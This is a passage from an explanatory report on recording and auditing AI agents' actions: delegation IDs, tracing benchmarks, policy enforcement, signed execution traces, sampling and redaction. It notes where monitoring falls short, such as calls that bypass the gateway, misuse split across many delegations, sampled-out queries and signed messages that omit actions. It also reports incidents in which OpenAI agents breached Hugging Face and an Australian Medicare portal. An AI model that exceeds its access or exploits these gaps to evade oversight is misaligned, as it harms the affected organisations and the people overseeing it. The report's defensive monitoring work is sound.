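- **Time window:** group events that occur within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other, using whichever window works best for each pattern.
- **Hybrid:** start with traces and sessions, then merge groups that are close in time and share a user, agent and tool. This is meant to approximate current practice with SIEMs.

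One measure was recall, the share of a delegation's events that a method correctly recovered. The table gives the median delegation, with the 5th percentile in brackets:

| Recall | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Sub-agents | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Repeated attempts | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

Traces alone did very badly on two of the three patterns. The median delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces in the parallel reads and 55 in the repeated attempts, so any one trace held only a small part of the work. This shows how little a trace can recover when software doesn't pass context along.

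The sub-agent pattern was supposed to test the same problem across several agents, but the simulation gave each delegation one connected trace. The high recall on this pattern is therefore not evidence that tracing works well with sub-agents.

The other measure was ambiguity, which Mishra and Sharad define as the number of groupings that fit the telemetry. Lower is better. The brackets here give the 95th percentile:

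| Ambiguity | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 1 (2) | 169 (314) | 1,543 (1,543) |
| Sub-agents | 1 (1) | 10,856 (12,379) | 107,718 (107,718) |
| Repeated attempts | 1 (2) | 130 (236) | 1,107 (1,107) |

The paper's discussion doesn't match its tables. The discussion attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace-only method and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid, but the tables list both figures under the time window. The tables are more credible on the first figure, since the ambiguity of 1 they list for the trace-only method fits a simulation in which each delegation had a single trace. They also list perfect recall for the hybrid, even at the 5th percentile, so they don't support the discussion's claim that the strongest existing method misses events.

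Perfect recall doesn't show that the hybrid worked well, because a method that put every event in the organisation into one group would also have a recall of 1. The experiment didn't measure precision, the share of events in a group that belong there, so it couldn't detect this kind of error.

The ambiguity figures are also hard to interpret. Mishra and Sharad prove that telemetry without a delegation ID always fits more than one grouping when there are several events and delegations. Yet the trace-only method has a median ambiguity of 1 throughout, so the figures must count something narrower than the definition.

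CIM achieved an ambiguity of 1 and a recall of 1 for every event that passed through the gateway. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this is true by construction. The gateway both wrote the delegation ID on each event and recorded the correct answers for the test. In the simulation, the gateway covered about 80% of tool calls, and the perfect scores don't apply to the rest.

The three methods Mishra and Sharad tested also did not include the most informative comparison, a plain `delegation_id` sent as ordinary metadata, which they describe as a natural competitor to their model. The results therefore support recording delegations but do not show how much their model's additional rules improve on a simple ID.

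#### Cost and query effort

A smaller test used real tool calls and produced about 70,000 events. The additional fields increased the average event size by 72%, from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Mishra and Sharad expect the added size and delay to be greater in a large deployment. Even so, the delay is tiny compared with a model call that takes seconds, and storage is the more likely concern.

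Searches took about as long to run with the model as without it. The difference was in how many steps an analyst had to write:

| Purpose of the search | Steps without CIM | Steps with CIM |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a task across systems | 6–9 | 1–2 |
| Follow authority through sub-agents | 5–8 | 1–2 |
| Detect a change in an agent's behaviour | 7–11 | 2 |
| Detect a pattern of possible data theft | 8–14 | 2–3 |

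Mishra and Sharad counted these steps themselves and didn't time any analysts. Their finding that a shared ID saves steps is convincing, because it removes the need to match users, times and tool names. The size of the savings would depend on how easily an organisation's logs can already be matched. Splunk sells software for collecting and searching this kind of data, so an independent test would be useful.

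### Actions that stay outside the record

Mishra and Sharad argue that a call that bypasses the gateway leaves a detectable gap, because a tool on the organisation's list will have no events during the delegation. For AI agents, missing events are weak evidence of a bypass, since an agent may legitimately skip a tool. The argument is stronger when the network blocks every route to a tool except the gateway.

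A dishonest employee could also split a task across several delegations so that none looks serious on its own. For example, ten delegations could each have an agent read one sensitive document, and an eleventh could have it share the result. An analyst could still find the pattern by searching for the employee's ID across all delegations, and an unusual number of short delegations could itself be a warning.

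### Whether agents can report the chain themselves

An organisation without a gateway might ask each agent to report where its work came from. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested how reliably agents do something similar. In 840 runs, teams of 1 to 16 agents passed information along a chain. Each agent had to report which hand-off it had received directly, whether it could see the original source, and how many transformation steps the information had been through. A run counted as complete only if every agent got all three right.

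The full chain of hand-offs (complete lineage) survived in 178 of the 840 runs, or 21%. Every team still finished all its tasks and kept the label showing where the information first came from, so checking only the finished work would not have revealed that the records were wrong.

The test is strict, especially for long chains. If each of 16 agents independently had a 95% chance of reporting correctly, all 16 would be right only 44% of the time. The scenarios were artificial, and the five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, were no longer the newest, so current models might do better. The chain also tracked information rather than authority, so the 21% isn't an estimate of how often agents would lose a delegation.

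A second study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that unclear instructions caused most of the errors. When the agents knew only the type of value each field required, 202 of 840 runs were complete. When the instructions also explained what a correct value meant, 834 were. This supports Mishra and Sharad's point that a format has to define a field as well as carry it. The improvement was smaller in a further set of scenarios, where agents with full explanations produced complete lineage only 69% of the time.

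The agents found permissions harder to report correctly. In the second study, some of the information included an outsider's claim about whether an action was allowed. The agents had to pass on this claim and make clear that it was untrusted. Even with full explanations, at least one agent got this wrong in 676 of the 840 runs. This suggests that a model may misreport whose permission came with its information even if it can describe where that information came from.

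The software that runs the agents can record the hand-offs without relying on a model. In a later test that did this, lineage was complete in all 480 runs. The sales agent's runtime could record delegations the same way. Since it starts `year-comparer`, it can request `del-52` from the gateway and attach it to the sub-agent's calls, and the model would not need to see or repeat the ID. If the sub-agent belongs to another company, the first company's runtime can record only the request it sent. The rest of the chain can be traced only if the other company keeps the delegation ID in its records.

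## What have shared records made possible in practice?

The joined record of the sales task is an invented example, but Elastic's security team has built part of such a record for two agents that its staff use. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that can read files, run code and work with services such as Slack and GitHub. *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* (Niemi, 2026) describes how the team collects and searches their telemetry. The post explains the system well, but it is weak evidence of how well the system performs, because Elastic sells the software used to collect and search the telemetry and ends the post by offering a free trial.

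### Elastic's record of its own agents

Claude Code and Cowork send their telemetry over OTLP as five types of event:

| Event | What it records |
|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | What the user asked the agent to do |
| `api_request` | A model call, with the model, cost, token counts and delay |
| `tool_decision` | Whether a setting or the user approved a tool call |
| `tool_result` | The tool, its MCP server, whether it succeeded and how long it took |
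| `api_error` | An error message and status code |

Every event also has fields for the user (`user.email`), the organisation (`organization.id`), the session (`session.id`) and the prompt (`prompt.id`), plus a number that counts upwards through each session (`event.sequence`). An analyst who finds a suspicious command can search for its session ID, sort the events by `event.sequence` and read what the user asked and what the agent did before and after. If `prompt.id` stays the same for everything that follows from one prompt, as its name suggests, the analyst could also use it to separate two tasks that one employee gives the same agent.

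Many of the field names are Anthropic's own, such as `tool_name` instead of OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.tool.name`. Elastic therefore benefited more from OpenTelemetry's shared transport than from its shared vocabulary.

The agents send their events to an OpenTelemetry collector, which Niemi calls a gateway, though it doesn't sit between the agents and their tools. The collector checks an access token, reads the service name and stores the two agents' events separately. In Niemi's published configuration, it accepts a single shared token, so the check doesn't confirm the email address in an event.

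The team also had to prepare the data before analysts could use it. Elastic's database stores OpenTelemetry attributes as text by default, so it couldn't add up costs or average durations until the team defined eight fields as numbers. Tool arguments arrive as one long string, which the team's software unpacks so that analysts can search for a particular shell command or MCP server.

#### Settings for prompts and tool arguments

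Claude Code sends no telemetry by default. When someone turns telemetry on, it still leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless two more settings, `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` and `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, are on. Niemi's example turns on both through managed settings, which the IT department installs and users can't override. According to Anthropic's documentation, settings stored with a project's code can't turn on telemetry or content capture, or change where the data is sent, but they can turn telemetry off in some cases.

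Once an administrator sets up Cowork's export in Anthropic's admin portal, the events include prompts and tool details by default. A company that enabled both products with as few settings as possible would therefore get the full text from Cowork and redacted text from Claude Code. Cowork also runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, so the export fails without an error unless the administrator allows Cowork to reach the collector.

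#### The detections

In April 2026, Elastic's team was still building detections and investigation tools for these uses:

| Use | What an analyst would look for |
|---|---|
| Auditing tool calls | Unauthorised access to data, unusual commands, unexpected MCP servers |
| Reconstructing sessions | Everything before and after a suspicious call |
| Checking approvals | Users who click "always allow" for risky tools |
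| Tracking costs | Unusually expensive sessions or users |
| Comparing with endpoint data | What a command did on the employee's computer |

Security software on the computer collects endpoint data by recording which programs start, which files they write and which network connections they open. The agent's events show the command it ran and the prompt before it, and the endpoint data shows the command's effects. Niemi matches the two by time and computer, the same method that gave ambiguous results for the sales agents' shared database login. It should work better on a laptop with one user, but two Claude Code sessions running at once could still be hard to separate.

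Niemi reports no measured benefit and doesn't say how many incidents the team found, how many false alarms it had or whether investigations became faster. The deployment shows that a security team can collect this data with existing tools, but the case that the data improves security depends on how plausible its uses are. Elastic has since turned part of the work into products. *Claude Cowork*, from Elastic, describes an integration with ready-made searches for tool calls and costs, and the company lists version 0.2.1 of its Claude Code integration as a technical preview.

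IBM has used OpenTelemetry to debug its own agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai et al., 2026) describes a system in which specialised agents answer engineers' questions about monitoring data. Five of its six agents record their model and tool calls as traces, so developers can connect a wrong answer to the model call, tool call or choice of agent that produced it. However, each agent writes a separate log, so developers must join the logs to follow a request across several agents. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing trace context over A2A would let developers follow the request directly. They don't measure how often the traces led developers to the right cause.

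### Finding where a failure began

In a controlled experiment, *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) removed different parts of agents' traces and tested whether language models could still find the step where a failure began.

The failures are easy to notice but hard to trace. Suppose the sales agent should read this year's figures but chooses a file labelled `q3-previous`. The file store opens last year's spreadsheet, the agent writes its summary, and a final check finds that the figures are wrong. Every step before the check reports success, even though the failure began when the agent chose the wrong file.

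Zhu and Pu generated 312 traces of agents updating tickets, documents or orders, of which 216 contained a fault. In each faulty run, one of nine components, such as planning or memory, introduced a valid reference to the wrong record. A later step used the reference and successfully updated that record, and a final check then failed. The faulty traces formed 108 pairs that shared a task and a final failure, but the faults in each pair began in different places.

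The benchmark divides the contents of a trace into seven groups:

| Group | What it contains | In the sales example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The component, event type and tool | `sales-summariser`, `read_file` |
| Decision | The reference that a component chose | `q3-previous` |
| Provenance | What each reference stands for, and any retrieved documents | `q3-previous` means last year's file |
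| Relation | Links between steps and hand-offs | The read followed a particular model call |
| State | Tool inputs, results and changes to memory | The rows in the file |
| Verification | Expected and actual values in the check | This year's file, last year's file |
| Terminal | Final status and error text | "Check failed" |

The main test used 144 faulty traces and 72 clean ones. Five models (Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) read each trace with various groups blanked out and chose the step where the fault began. These are the lowest and highest scores among the five:

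| Groups left in the trace | Correct step found |
|---|---|
| All seven | 40.3–100% |
| All except decision | 0% |
| All except provenance | 9.0–66.0% |
| All except relation | 56.2–100% |
| All except state | 81.2–100% |
| All except verification | 39.6–99.3% |
| All except terminal | 41.0–100% |
| Identity, decision, provenance and verification | 86.1–100% |
| Decision, provenance and verification | 5.6–61.8% |
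| State, verification and terminal | 0% |

Decision content mattered most, followed by provenance and identity. The benchmark's design partly guarantees the result for decisions. Without decision content, the two traces in each pair are identical, so a model that gives both the same answer gets at most one right and scores no higher than 50%. The scores fell further, to zero, because the models nearly always chose the later step where the wrong reference took effect.

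Removing provenance lowered the five models' scores by 19 to 80 percentage points. Adding identity to a trace that had only decision, provenance and verification data raised scores by 38 to 94 points.

More data sometimes made the diagnosis less accurate. Qwen found the correct step in 40.3% of cases with the full trace, but in at least 86.1% when it had only identity, decision, provenance and verification data. Zhu and Pu suggest that extra detail about later steps can lead a model to miss the origin of the failure.

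#### The result for OpenTelemetry

Zhu and Pu also reduced all 312 traces to fields they considered compatible with OpenTelemetry. The models still scored at least 99.5% at detecting failures, on a measure that counts both missed failures and false alarms. But they found the correct step in at most 0.5% of cases, and 99% of their answers pointed to a later symptom.

This result is weaker evidence about OpenTelemetry than it seems, because Zhu and Pu chose the fields themselves, and used the same set for OpenInference, instead of testing the output of real instrumentation. The GenAI conventions' opt-in attributes could include a choice such as `q3-previous`. A default trace leaves those attributes out, so the test is better evidence about default traces. An organisation that wants to find the origin of this type of failure should record the agent's choices and what each reference meant at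 the time.

#### When the trace can't give an answer

The benchmark also tests whether models admit that the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu showed them traces from which they had removed every difference between the two possible origins. The instructions told the models to abstain in such cases. When the traces still contained plenty of other detail, the models often named an origin anyway:

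| Model | Named an origin | Named an origin when told to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

No model gave an unsupported answer when the traces contained very little. A detailed trace with one important gap is therefore riskier to give to a model than an obviously incomplete one. The stricter instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more of the cases it could have solved, 34.0% compared with 24.3% before.

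The main results held in a new set of traces from the same generator. In a small test with another type of fault, GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of 25 fault origins with the full trace and none without decision content. Both tests used artificial faults. On 218 public traces of natural agent failures, the five models found the decisive step in 9.6–24.3% of cases with the full content and none with the content removed. Recording content seems to be necessary for this kind of diagnosis, but it was far from enough on natural failures.

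### Recording a violation and preventing it

A record of what went wrong can arrive too late to stop it. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) compared a system that only displays telemetry with several that act on what agents do.

Pathak and Jain built five agents that process online orders containing personal data about EU citizens. In each of ten runs, the agents carried out 500 operations, 25 of which deliberately broke a rule. There were four types of violation: missing consent, bias above a set threshold, data sent to the wrong region, and unauthorised access. They counted a violation as prevented only if the system blocked it before the operation finished.

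| Approach | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly acted on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry with a dashboard | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Access rules written in Cedar, Amazon's policy language | 76.8% | 2.5% |
| Separate checks on each agent | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| Pathak and Jain's system | 98.3% | 0.9% |

The dashboard took about 15 seconds to show a violation and could not block one automatically. By Pathak and Jain's definition, it should have prevented almost nothing, and they don't explain how it reached a prevention rate of 27.1%. That figure is therefore poor evidence of how much a record prevents by itself.

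Pathak and Jain's system adds facts to each OpenTelemetry span, such as how sensitive the data is, where it may go and which agents have handled it. Software checks the span against 25 rules and can allow the activity, raise an alert, flag it, redirect it or isolate the agent. The history of hand-offs is especially useful. In one example, an ordering agent passes EU data to a shipping agent, which passes it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each hand-off looks acceptable on its own, so software can detect the violation only if it knows where the data came from. When they removed the added context, 12.4% of violations went undetected.

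The system typically acts 127 milliseconds after a span ends, when the step is normally complete, so it can prevent a violation only if an "operation" includes later steps that it can still block. If the sales agent opened `salaries.xlsx`, such a system might stop it from posting the salaries to the chat channel, but the agent would already have read the file. A gateway that checks each request before forwarding it could refuse the read.

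If it acted automatically at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, the system would block nearly all of the 25 violations but also act on about four legitimate operations per run.

Pathak and Jain also report that their system prevented 99.7% of violations in 12,000 traces without deliberate violations. They count about 37 failures, which is 0.3% of the 12,000 traces. The 99.7% therefore appears to be a share of traces rather than violations, and it isn't comparable with the 98.3%.

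The comparison also favours their design because they created the violations from known patterns, configured the competing systems themselves and gave none of those systems the history of hand-offs. The study supports the narrower point that a history of hand-offs can help software catch violations that separate checks miss. It doesn't show how large the advantage would be over competitors with the same information.

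### How long attribution took in two incidents

Two incidents in 2026 involved agents run by OpenAI. Each affected an outside organisation, so the agents' records and the records of the systems they reached were held by different organisations.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connected it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
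| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from the activity to the connection | 7 days after it ended | About 8 weeks |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system but didn't know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face eventually reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

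The link came from records at both companies. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls in OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account at an outside storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also seen the same storage account and the hostname of one of OpenAI's servers. These shared values linked the two companies' records, as a token ID or trace ID would in the sales task.

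The delay was only partly due to missing records. OpenAI had received alerts about related activity on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack, and acknowledges in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

After making the connection, investigators used more detailed records to understand the agents' behaviour. OpenAI reviewed its models' recorded reasoning, actions and final outputs from past training and evaluation runs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

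In the Medicare case, an agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal. OpenAI found the activity by searching its own records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, describes a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. (The Australian documents date the access to 19 June, local time.)

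OpenAI then took about four more weeks to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agency's security staff first saw the email on 11 September and on 14 September began checking whether the reported flaw was real. The government later began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency.

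The portal's operator had not itself detected the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

It is unclear whether a shared format would have shortened either delay. In the Medicare case, OpenAI already had the record of the agent's run, and much of the difficulty was finding it among its other stored data. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day.

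## Can the records be trusted, and what do they expose?

OpenAI could find the Medicare run because it had kept a record of it. In other cases the record may be wrong or missing, and the person reading it may not be able to tell. A record can mislead in three ways:

| Problem | Example from the sales task | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or its host writes a false value | A span lists `read_file` when the agent queried the customer table | The database's own log |
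| Someone alters the record later | An administrator changes the agent's name on a stored event | A signature, or a copy held elsewhere |
| The record is missing | The agent's software loses its connection to the collector | A gap in numbering, or counts that don't match |

Authenticating an agent prevents it from using another agent's name, but its software still fills in most of the other values in the record. A false value can be accidental, as when an agent stops early but reports success. AAIF therefore recommends generating the summary of a run from its trace and event log instead of from the model's account. This protects against errors in the model's account, but not against an attacker who controls the computer that writes the trace.

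A second record from a system the agent doesn't control is a much better check. Having two events for one database query was a nuisance in the SIEM, but it helps here because an attacker who wanted to hide the query would have to falsify both the agent's span and the database's audit log.

### When nothing is reported

An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a workflow in which events enter a service, pass through a processing stage and reach storage. One of these transfers drops events, but every service stays available and error rates stay low, so the operator has no warning that the stored data is incomplete.

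Honeycomb found a similar fault while deliberately testing how its own systems fail. Its *Always. Enable. Keepalives* describes how applications stopped sending telemetry for more than 15 minutes. Honeycomb's engineers fixed the problem by turning on keepalives, small messages that test whether a connection still works. For a company whose agents make 2 million tool calls a day at a steady rate, a 15-minute gap would affect about 21,000 calls. The entire 41-second sales task could fall within that gap.

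Some of those records may arrive late, because software can store telemetry and retry. A search made during the gap would find nothing, while the same search an hour later might find everything. Others never arrive, and several checks can help to reveal the loss:

- **Heartbeats.** The software that runs the agents sends a short record every minute, even when no agent is working. Without a heartbeat, a quiet weekend looks the same as a broken connection. Honeycomb's *Diagnose a Silent Outage* describes a "Presence" signal for checking whether a service has gone quiet because of a real problem or an expected change.
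- **Sequence numbers.** If a session's events jump from 41 to 43, one is missing. Claude Code's `event.sequence` allows this check. It can't reveal that the last few events are missing unless the session ends with a record of the total.
- **Counts at each stage.** If the gateway handled 500 calls and the SIEM stored 480 events, someone needs to find the other 20. The collector can help to locate the loss because it publishes metrics and logs about its own work by default, as OpenTelemetry's *Internal telemetry* explains. But it can't count events that never reached it.

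A company can also test its records by causing a failure on purpose. Cory Minton of Splunk recommends this for dashboards in IT Brew's *Green dashboards during outages could mean gaps within an environment*. He says that dashboards can stay green in a real outage because the company monitors only part of its systems. An agent that nobody has connected to the collector leaves the same kind of gap. The collector has never received anything from it, so it has no missing heartbeats or gaps in a sequence to detect. Only an inventory or another system's log would show that the agent exists.

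### Sampling

Organisations also discard records on purpose to save money. If the company with 2 million tool calls a day samples them at 1%, it keeps 20,000. As with Google's Dapper, recurring faults will still show up. A fault that slows one call in 1,000 affects 2,000 calls a day, and about 20 of them will be in the sample. But a single improper query has only a 1% chance of being kept.

Repeated misuse is also easy to miss. If an agent makes ten improper queries in ten separate traces, the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The agent would have to make 69 such queries, each in a separate trace, before the company had an even chance of recording one. If all ten are in the same trace, sampling by trace keeps or discards them together, so the chance is still 1%.

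#### Deciding at the start of a trace

Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace when the trace begins. The flag at the end of the `traceparent` header can pass this decision on, so that every service records or skips the same trace. Software then doesn't need to send spans that would be discarded. But the decision is made before anyone knows what the agent will do, so a run that deletes customer data has the same chance of being kept as one that reads a public web page.

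#### Deciding at the end of a trace

Tail sampling selects which traces to keep after their spans arrive. A collector can keep every trace that contains an error or a slow step, plus a small share of the rest. This works less well for misuse, because an agent can read `salaries.xlsx` quickly and without an error. To keep that trace reliably, the collector needs a rule about the file or the type of data, and the span has to contain the value the rule checks.

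The collector also needs a time limit for deciding whether to keep a trace. Suppose the limit is 30 seconds after it receives the first span. In the sales task, the first model call ends at 09:14:05, so the decision comes at 09:14:35. The agent posts its message seven seconds later, too late for a rule about messages to save the trace. A longer wait uses more memory because the collector must hold every unfinished trace. According to the blog post *OpenTelemetry Collector*, memory use rises when traffic increases or storage slows down, and a collector that reaches its limit starts to drop data or crashes. The collector is therefore most likely to lose records during a serious incident.

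#### Keeping consequential actions separately

A company can avoid these problems by sampling traces for the operations team and sending a separate, unsampled stream of short events to the security team. The gateway would write one event for each consequential action, whether or not the trace is kept.

It is hard to decide which actions are consequential. AAIF suggests marking tool calls that have side effects, such as sending a message or changing a file. In the sales task, that would include `post_message` but neither of the customer queries. Data theft starts with a read, so the stream should also include reads of confidential data. It would be simpler to record every tool call. Mishra and Sharad measured 588 bytes per event, so 2 million calls a day would take up about 1.2 gigabytes daily before copies and indexes.

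The audit stream should have its own queue, so that a flood of ordinary spans can't push out audit events. The company also has to decide what the gateway does when it can't write an event. The gateway can refuse the tool call, which stops agents from working, or forward the call without a record. Refusing makes sense for a payment, but probably not for a search of public web pages.

An unsampled event can still contain the ID of a trace that the company has discarded. A tail-sampling rule that keeps traces with consequential actions would preserve many of the links between events and traces.

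### Signed and chained records

Someone could still change a stored event later, but two common tools make changes detectable. A hash function turns a message into a short value, and changing even one character gives a different value. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since.

The Verified Execution Trace combines the two. Laws, Lazou and colleagues designed it for groups of agents with different operators, where no single organisation has a complete log (*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Each agent does the part of a task it can and passes the rest to another agent.

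Suppose `year-comparer` belongs to another company. The sales agent adds up this quarter's sales and passes on the comparison, and `year-comparer` sends the finished summary to the employee. The protocol produces three messages:

| | Message 0 | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Employee | `sales-summariser` | `year-comparer` |
| Sent to | `sales-summariser` | `year-comparer` | Employee |
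| Result | None | This quarter's total | Finished summary |
| Remaining work | Summarise sales and compare with last year | Compare with last year | None |
| Hash of previous message | None | `5c1e` | `a83f` |

Each message also has a timestamp, a step number, the task ID, the deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on the task. The record builds up as follows:

1. The employee's software creates the task ID, sets the deadline and the list of agents, and signs message 0.
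2. The sales agent checks message 0 and does its part. It puts the hash of message 0 in message 1, signs message 1 and sends both messages on.
3. `year-comparer` checks what it has received. It can verify only the sales agent's signature or every signature and hash so far. It also confirms that the deadline and list of agents still match the employee's original request.
4. `year-comparer` adds message 2, which contains the hash of message 1, and returns all three to the employee.

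If someone later changes the sales total in message 1, the sales agent's signature no longer matches the message, and neither does the hash in message 2. That person would need both agents' private keys to hide the change.

An auditor with the complete trace can check that:

- the user's signature and every agent's signature are valid
- each message contains the hash of the one before it
- the task ID, deadline and list of agents never change, and every agent is on the list
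- the recipient of each message is the sender of the next, and no step number is missing
- the times are in order, allowing for small differences between clocks, and fall before the deadline
- the last message is addressed to the user and contains a result

If every check passes, the auditor has strong evidence of who passed what to whom and in what order. Laws and colleagues prove that nobody can fake an honest agent's message, or change the history before it, without forging a signature or finding two messages with the same hash. The proof also assumes that each public key belongs to the right agent. If an agent signs two different messages for the same step and the auditor obtains both, the messages prove that the agent broke the rules.

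The auditor can't always narrow suspicion to one agent. When a message arrives with an invalid signature, the sender may have sent it that way or the recipient may have altered it, so the auditor suspects both. If a task never comes back, the auditor asks the agents for their copies of the trace, finds the last hand-off and suspects the two agents involved. These conclusions assume that dishonest agents don't work together and that messages between honest agents always arrive. On the open internet, an ordinary network failure could put two honest agents under suspicion.

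#### The reported cost

Laws and colleagues measured the protocol on 20 tasks, with five attempts at each. They call the added time negligible because the agents' model calls take much longer than signing and checking. They recommend that each agent check the whole trace, which can catch tampering while the task is still running.

The result is convincing for short tasks. The teams had four agents, and in ordinary runs a task took about three steps. In longer chains, the number of signature checks grows faster than the number of steps, because each agent repeats the earlier checks. A chain of three steps needs six checks, and a chain of 100 steps needs 5,050. Messages also get longer because each agent forwards the full history.

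The auditor can also use a language model to look for agents that followed the protocol but worked against the user. In tests with one dishonest agent, the auditor's list of suspects included that agent 98% of the time, and an audit that used the model took about 3.3 seconds. But the model was told that an attack had occurred, so the tests don't show how often it would flag an honest agent that had merely made a mistake.

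#### What a signature can't show

A signature shows who made a statement and that it hasn't changed, but the statement can still be false or incomplete. Laws and colleagues describe their trace as covering every action in the system, but each message has fields only for a result and the remaining work. The sales agent could read `salaries.xlsx`, query the customer table three times and sign a message that contains only the correct sales total, and the message would pass every check.

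Signing each tool call would give more detail, but an agent could still leave a call out. An investigator needs a record from the gateway or the tool to detect the omission. The two methods work well together because the gateway can record calls that the agent omits, and the chain can show whether someone later removed one of the gateway's events.

Someone who steals a private key can also produce valid signatures. A company that holds all the keys to its own log could rewrite the log from the beginning and sign it again. To limit this, the company can send the latest hash to an outside organisation every hour. It could still rewrite events since the last deposit, but changing earlier ones would create a mismatch with the deposited hashes.

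### Prompts, tool arguments and outputs

A complete and unaltered record may still lack the prompt and the tool's arguments and output, which investigators need to see what someone asked for and what the agent did. This content may also include customers' personal data, passwords or trade secrets, so the GenAI conventions leave it out by default.

The four main ways to protect this content lead to quite different records of the agent that opened `salaries.xlsx`:

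| Approach | What an investigator could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | That a file read succeeded, and how long it took | The file's name is missing |
| Redaction at source | The file's name, but no salaries | Nobody can restore a removed value |
| External storage with separate access | The name and the contents, after approval | The store needs strong protection |
| Short retention | Everything, until the deletion date | Evidence may be gone before anyone looks for it |

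**Recording only metadata** is the safest default, but it makes diagnosis much harder. In Zhu and Pu's experiment, the models found none of the fault origins once the agents' choices were missing from the traces. AAIF suggests a compromise called a context receipt, which lists the IDs and versions of the documents an agent retrieved, the versions of its prompt and tools, and the search text or a hash of it. An investigator could then use the file's ID to tell that the agent had opened the salary file, without having to see anyone's pay. Metadata can itself be confidential, as with a file name such as `redundancies-october.xlsx`.

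AAIF recommends removing sensitive values as early as possible, ideally in the software that runs the agent. A collector can also remove them if it runs inside the company's trusted systems. AAIF's example span replaces the tool's arguments with a marker, keeps a short summary of the result and adds a field showing that data was redacted. Like the gateway's "unbound/unknown" value, the marker shows that the software didn't just fail to record the data.

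Automatic redaction will miss some sensitive text, because a confidential remark in ordinary prose is harder to recognise than a card number. It also runs in the agent's software, so an attacker who controls that software could redact the evidence. Redaction has to happen before signing, because if a collector removes a customer's name from a signed span, the signature no longer matches.

OpenTelemetry already recommends storing sensitive content externally in production, with only a reference on the span. An investigator could then search the ordinary records freely and request the content of one run. The store should log each request, since people who read prompts may misuse them. If the span also contains a hash of the content, the investigator can check that nobody has changed the stored copy. Short values, such as salaries, need a secret random value added before hashing, because otherwise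 someone could hash every plausible salary and look for a match.

Separate storage also makes deletion easier. A message in the Verified Execution Trace contains its result in full, so removing a customer's details would break the chain. If the message contained only a hash of the result, the company could delete the stored result and still verify the chain.

Deleting content after 30 days limits how much a thief could steal at once. But in the Medicare case, with its eight-week delay, this policy would have deleted the run's content before OpenAI knew it mattered. A company can reduce this risk by keeping short audit events for longer than content and by suspending deletion for any run under investigation. Legal requirements may set a minimum or maximum retention period.

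Records can be kept without storing them in an expensive search system. A blog post on the cost of telemetry, *the mirror is part of the machine*, gives the example of a company that may need to keep audit records for 90 days but doesn't need every debugging message in a fast, searchable index for that long.

AAIF advises starting with metadata and capturing raw content only for sampled runs, failures or a debug mode that someone deliberately turns on. This is sensible for debugging but leaves a gap for security. The improper file read succeeded, so it would not be captured as a failure, and it would probably not be in the sample. The company could also save the content of any step that accesses confidential data in the separate store. Saving the content of every step would be the wrong default for most companies.

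### Keeping sensitive values out of baggage

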